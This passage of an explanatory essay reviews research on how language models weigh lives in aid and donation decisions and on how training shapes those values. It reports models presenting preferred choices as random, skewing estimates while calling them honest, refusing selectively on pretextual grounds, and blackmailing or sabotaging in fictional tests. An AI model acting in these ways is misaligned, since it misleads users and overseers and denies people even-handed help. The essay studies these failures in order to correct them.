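A lottery gives both patients the same chance, which fits the view that their lives have equal worth. But the two patients were otherwise identical, and the prompt offered a lottery as an option. The experiment did not vary the patients' nationality or how vividly the prompt described them, so the same models might still favour a patient with a moving story.

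Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for equality with money. Most models split it equally in simple allocation games, and they showed stronger aversion to inequality than people did in similar experiments. But hiding the social context shifted their choices, so a model's tendency to split money equally may depend on whether it identifies the problem as one about fairness.

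### Preferences that reach advice

A model that endorses a lottery may not run a fair one. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. Several models more often chose the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could use as a source of randomness, and they mostly presented these choices as random. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens when a model draws lots between patients, but a hospital could avoid the risk by using an ordinary random number generator.

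Betley and colleagues also found that models shifted their factual estimates to favour a good cause. They asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, where an answer below 40 million would trigger the good donation, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates fell from 54 million to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described them as honest. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good donation.

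This gap between principle and behaviour is clearer than Raiyan's, because the model itself stated the principle while breaking it. It matters for aid because needs assessments depend on estimates. A model that favoured one crisis could estimate a higher number of people in need there and call the figure unbiased, with nothing in its written reasoning to suggest it was insincere. The giraffe question is artificial, though, and it revealed a preference for good causes in general.

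Models' preferences also predict their advice about donations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of 72 recipients they preferred, then asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rank correlations between preferences and advice were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

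All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they preferred less, and three of them also appealed to neutrality selectively. These three cited a need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals involving their least preferred recipients, but in only 1% to 2% of those involving their most preferred. When refusing questions about their most preferred recipients, they nearly always told the user that the choice was a personal decision.

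The advice is not necessarily biased, because donors may have good reasons to prefer some recipients, such as their effectiveness. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and told them that the decision was subjective. The result is still relevant to exchange rates between lives, because a preference found by asking a model to choose between two options can reappear when a user asks for advice.

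The models did not work noticeably harder for the recipients they preferred. On a reading test, two models were more accurate when working for their preferred recipients, but by less than one percentage point, and on harder tasks Slama and colleagues found no effect. Zhou and Ackerman likewise found that the prospect of saving preferred lives did not improve a model's writing. However, the writing was worse when a win would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. Models may therefore respond to a clear moral difference between causes while showing no sign of working harder for one nationality than another.

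Skewed advice affects relief only if people follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people with real money to donate gave an average of £25.80 after talking with a language model, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment measured how much people gave, not which victims they chose to help, and a model's preferences might have more influence on that choice. Also, if an agency let a model rank applications automatically, there would be no donor who could ignore its advice.

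## What post-training changes

Suppose a language model finishes pretraining with a tendency to treat three distant lives as equal to one nearby life. Post-training could remove, hide, reverse or strengthen this weighting. The table gives invented exchange rates for each case, in distant lives per nearby life, on two tasks. In the direct choice, the model chooses which of two groups to save. In the other task, it divides an emergency budget while writing a long report, and nobody mentions fairness.

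| Effect of post-training | Direct choice | Budget within a report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 |
| Removes the weighting | 1 | 1 |
| Hides it | 1 | 3 |
| Reverses it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strengthens it | 6 | 6 |

A direct question can't show whether post-training removed the weighting or only hid it, and even the budget task may not reveal a hidden weighting. A researcher could also train the model a little more on something unrelated, such as coding, and see whether the weighting returns. *Alignment Pretraining* cites evidence that models tend to revert in this way. A researcher could also change the character the model plays. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If a model counted lives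 equally only under its own name, post-training would have hidden the weighting.

The effects can also combine, so that a model favours distant people in direct choices and nearby people in its budgets. Post-training might explain why models rank poorer countries first when they choose whom to save, but the base versions of those models may already have had the same ranking. Nobody seems to have published exchange rates between lives for those base versions.

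### Comparing a model before and after

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can suggest what post-training changed, but it can also mislead, because post-training makes answers more consistent. Suppose a base model chooses a nearby group over an equally large distant group 64% of the time, and the post-trained version does so 86% of the time. The post-trained model may have become more decisive about everything, including the number of people, while still trading lives at the same rate. For example, the base model could have a utility gap of 0.5 between the groups and a slope of 0.25 (the rise in utility per unit of log group size), and the post-trained model a gap of 1.5 and a slope of 0.75. The exchange rate would be exp(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = exp(1.5 ÷ 0.75) = 7.4 in both cases. More uniform answers likewise produced most of the apparent increase in bias between the two Llama models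 in the five-dollar experiment.

A base model also has no fixed character, so it might weight lives differently when continuing an ethics exam than when continuing a newsroom memo. Telling it that it is an AI assistant makes the comparison fairer, but then the test measures how the model predicts an assistant would behave.

Base models may also be trained on more than ordinary web text. Many developers end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses selected, higher-quality text. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions at this stage, to teach them the format of the tests.

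An experiment gives stronger evidence if it changes the data in one stage of training and keeps the other stage the same.

### Changing the post-training data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as support, neutral or oppose.

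Opinions changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The smaller Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It was already close to its most neutral after 9% of the training. Training it instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, increased neutral answers by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15.

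These changes matched the training data. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

The next stage is usually preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change from two standard datasets as minimal, which is slightly too strong because one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the better and worse answers differing mostly in style. They then created pairs of answers that took opposite positions and marked the supportive answer as better. Support for immigration rose by 53 points with one common algorithm, 15 with another and not at all with a third, which penalises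 a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

Ordinary fine-tuning data could therefore change how a model answers questions about the value of lives without anyone intending it. A model trained on many neutral answers might learn to decline to rank lives, which could hide a weighting without removing it. But fine-tuning may change a preference for earthquake victims over drought victims less than it changes a position on immigration, because a single example answer can show the position, while the preference shows only across many answers. The experiment can't show how much of a model's values comes from pretraining, which the researchers leave to later work.

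### Changing the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* did the reverse. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on text that differed in what it contained about AI systems, then gave them all the same post-training. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got extra machine-written documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

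Each of the 4,174 test questions offered a good and a bad action in a situation. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and none of those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
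| Documents about bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training did not erase the difference, but it did change the order of the models. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training corrects a tendency more easily when it is clear. More skewed training text may therefore not produce a more skewed chatbot.

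OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker results with the same documents. OpenAI used three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AI behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three copies then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

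After post-training, the three models ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of conversation, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. The three had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

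Several differences could explain why the effect was weaker. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, a sixteenth as many as *Alignment Pretraining* did, and added them only after pretraining. It also used a different kind of post-training. The results still suggest that documents influence a model most in situations like those they describe.

Both experiments used text about how AI systems behave, which may teach a model directly what to do as an AI assistant. A news report about an earthquake doesn't describe an assistant, so its influence on a model's choices could be much weaker. To test this, researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary news and another on news with more equal attention per death, post-train both in the same way and compare their exchange rates. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used for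 AI. That would be expensive for a university, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

Pretraining text can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Before fine-tuning their models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained them on documents discussing a specification, which is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The same examples of equal treatment might therefore teach one model a general principle and another only how to answer questions about nationality.

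### Training on advice and principles

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing coworkers for crimes in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused to misbehave in situations much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations.

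A dataset of about 3 million tokens produced the same improvement on the tests as one of 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. The model trained on advice also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was important, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

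Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters behaving admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's documents had little lasting effect, perhaps because its reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and coding, and Anthropic's on avoiding harm.

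Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not an experimental result, and it is consistent with the earlier findings. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic had used the better methods on every new model since Claude Opus 4.5, however, so Lindsey's judgment suggests that those methods did not solve the whole problem.

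Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent post-training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. The agents could measure their progress because all ten faults already had public benchmarks. Unequal weighting of lives has no established public benchmark, so someone would have to build one first.

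### Teaching a model to count lives equally

A developer could train a model on thousands of questions about whether to save ten Americans or ten Nigerians, with "equal" as the correct answer. Going by the experiments at Anthropic, this would probably improve the model's score on such questions but might do little to change how it briefs a minister or ranks grant applications. Examples of advice would be more promising training data. For example, a charity director might ask how to divide a budget between a flood and a famine, and the answer would explain why need, cost and the chance of success matter but the victims' nationality doesn't.

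Advice can also explain exceptions. A health ministry has special duties to its own residents, and a newspaper may reasonably write more about its own city. A model that learned only the word "equal" could apply it where it doesn't belong, or refuse to choose when a choice is necessary.

This training could still leave a slight preference for nearby victims, which would be hard to notice. An auditor can recognise blackmail in a single conversation, but each choice that favours nearby victims looks like an ordinary judgment call. If a model chooses the nearby group 55% of the time instead of 50%, an auditor needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a standard statistical test.

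The model that improves the training data may have the same weighting. Claude could make its advice fit the constitution better because it could recognise a poor answer, but it might not notice that an answer about the year's worst disasters leaves out a drought. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an existing model of human preferences to select examples of good behaviour. The results were worse than with their first method, they think because the preference model was bad at evaluating these situations.

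Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal a hidden weighting either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is developing tools to inspect a model's internal activity, and these might eventually detect a preference the model never states.

### Possible corrections

Nobody seems to have tested whether changing the news in training text would make a model weigh lives more equally. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on text about AI, where adding good documents worked much better than removing bad ones.

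**Adding base rates.** Developers could add textbook chapters, reports, news articles and other documents that state how many people die from each cause in each country. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught a model facts about its constitution better than conversations did. Adding documents would help correct a model's false beliefs about death tolls, but not the unequal weights it gives to lives. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points. Many poor countries also have unreliable death records, so generating thousands of documents from them could make a model very confident in false figures.

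A developer could reweight news stories to make attention per death equal across disasters. In the invented example of an earthquake (200 deaths, 100 stories) and a drought (8,000 deaths, 40 stories), the developer could keep only one earthquake story. Repeating each drought story 100 times would also work, but the model might then memorise the 40 articles without learning much more about droughts. A third option is to keep ten earthquake stories and repeat each drought story ten times, which gives 0.05 stories per death for both disasters (10 ÷ 200 and 400 ÷ 8,000).

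All three versions would make the model worse at predicting what the news covers, and those predictions are useful. An aid agency may need to know that a drought will probably get little coverage so it can start raising money early, and a media researcher may want to ask about the gap in coverage. Developers could instead keep the news as it is and add documents that explain how editors choose stories and which deaths they tend to leave out. The model would then learn the pattern of coverage along with the reason not to treat it as a ranking of lives.

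**Swapping the country or cause.** A developer could write pairs of requests that differ only in the country and train the model to treat them alike. If the model rates a flood appeal 7 out of 10 for Italy and 5 for Bangladesh, the training penalty could be the squared difference, (7 − 5)² = 4. This directly targets the weight the model gives each country, but the country often matters for good reasons. The same money may save more people in Bangladesh, and a model that learned to ignore the country would miss this. Causes are harder to swap, because people under rubble need help within hours and people in a drought may need it for months. Each request would have to state the cost, the number of lives saved and the chance of success, so that the country or cause made no difference to the right answer.

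A developer who trains on such pairs can no longer use similar pairs as an independent test. The developer would do better to train on, for example, pairs of countries in medical decisions and test on pairs of causes of death in news briefings.

An agency that can't retrain a model can give it every eligible crisis in one table, with deaths, people in need and the cost of helping, instead of asking about each appeal separately. The table corrects false beliefs about death tolls and includes crises the model would not have thought of. It may not correct how the model weighs them, since models favoured Rokia over a general fund even when they saw both options together. Adding Raiyan's instruction to consider lives saved per dollar would take almost no effort. If whoever compiles the table finds the crises by searching the news, the neglected ones will be missing from it.
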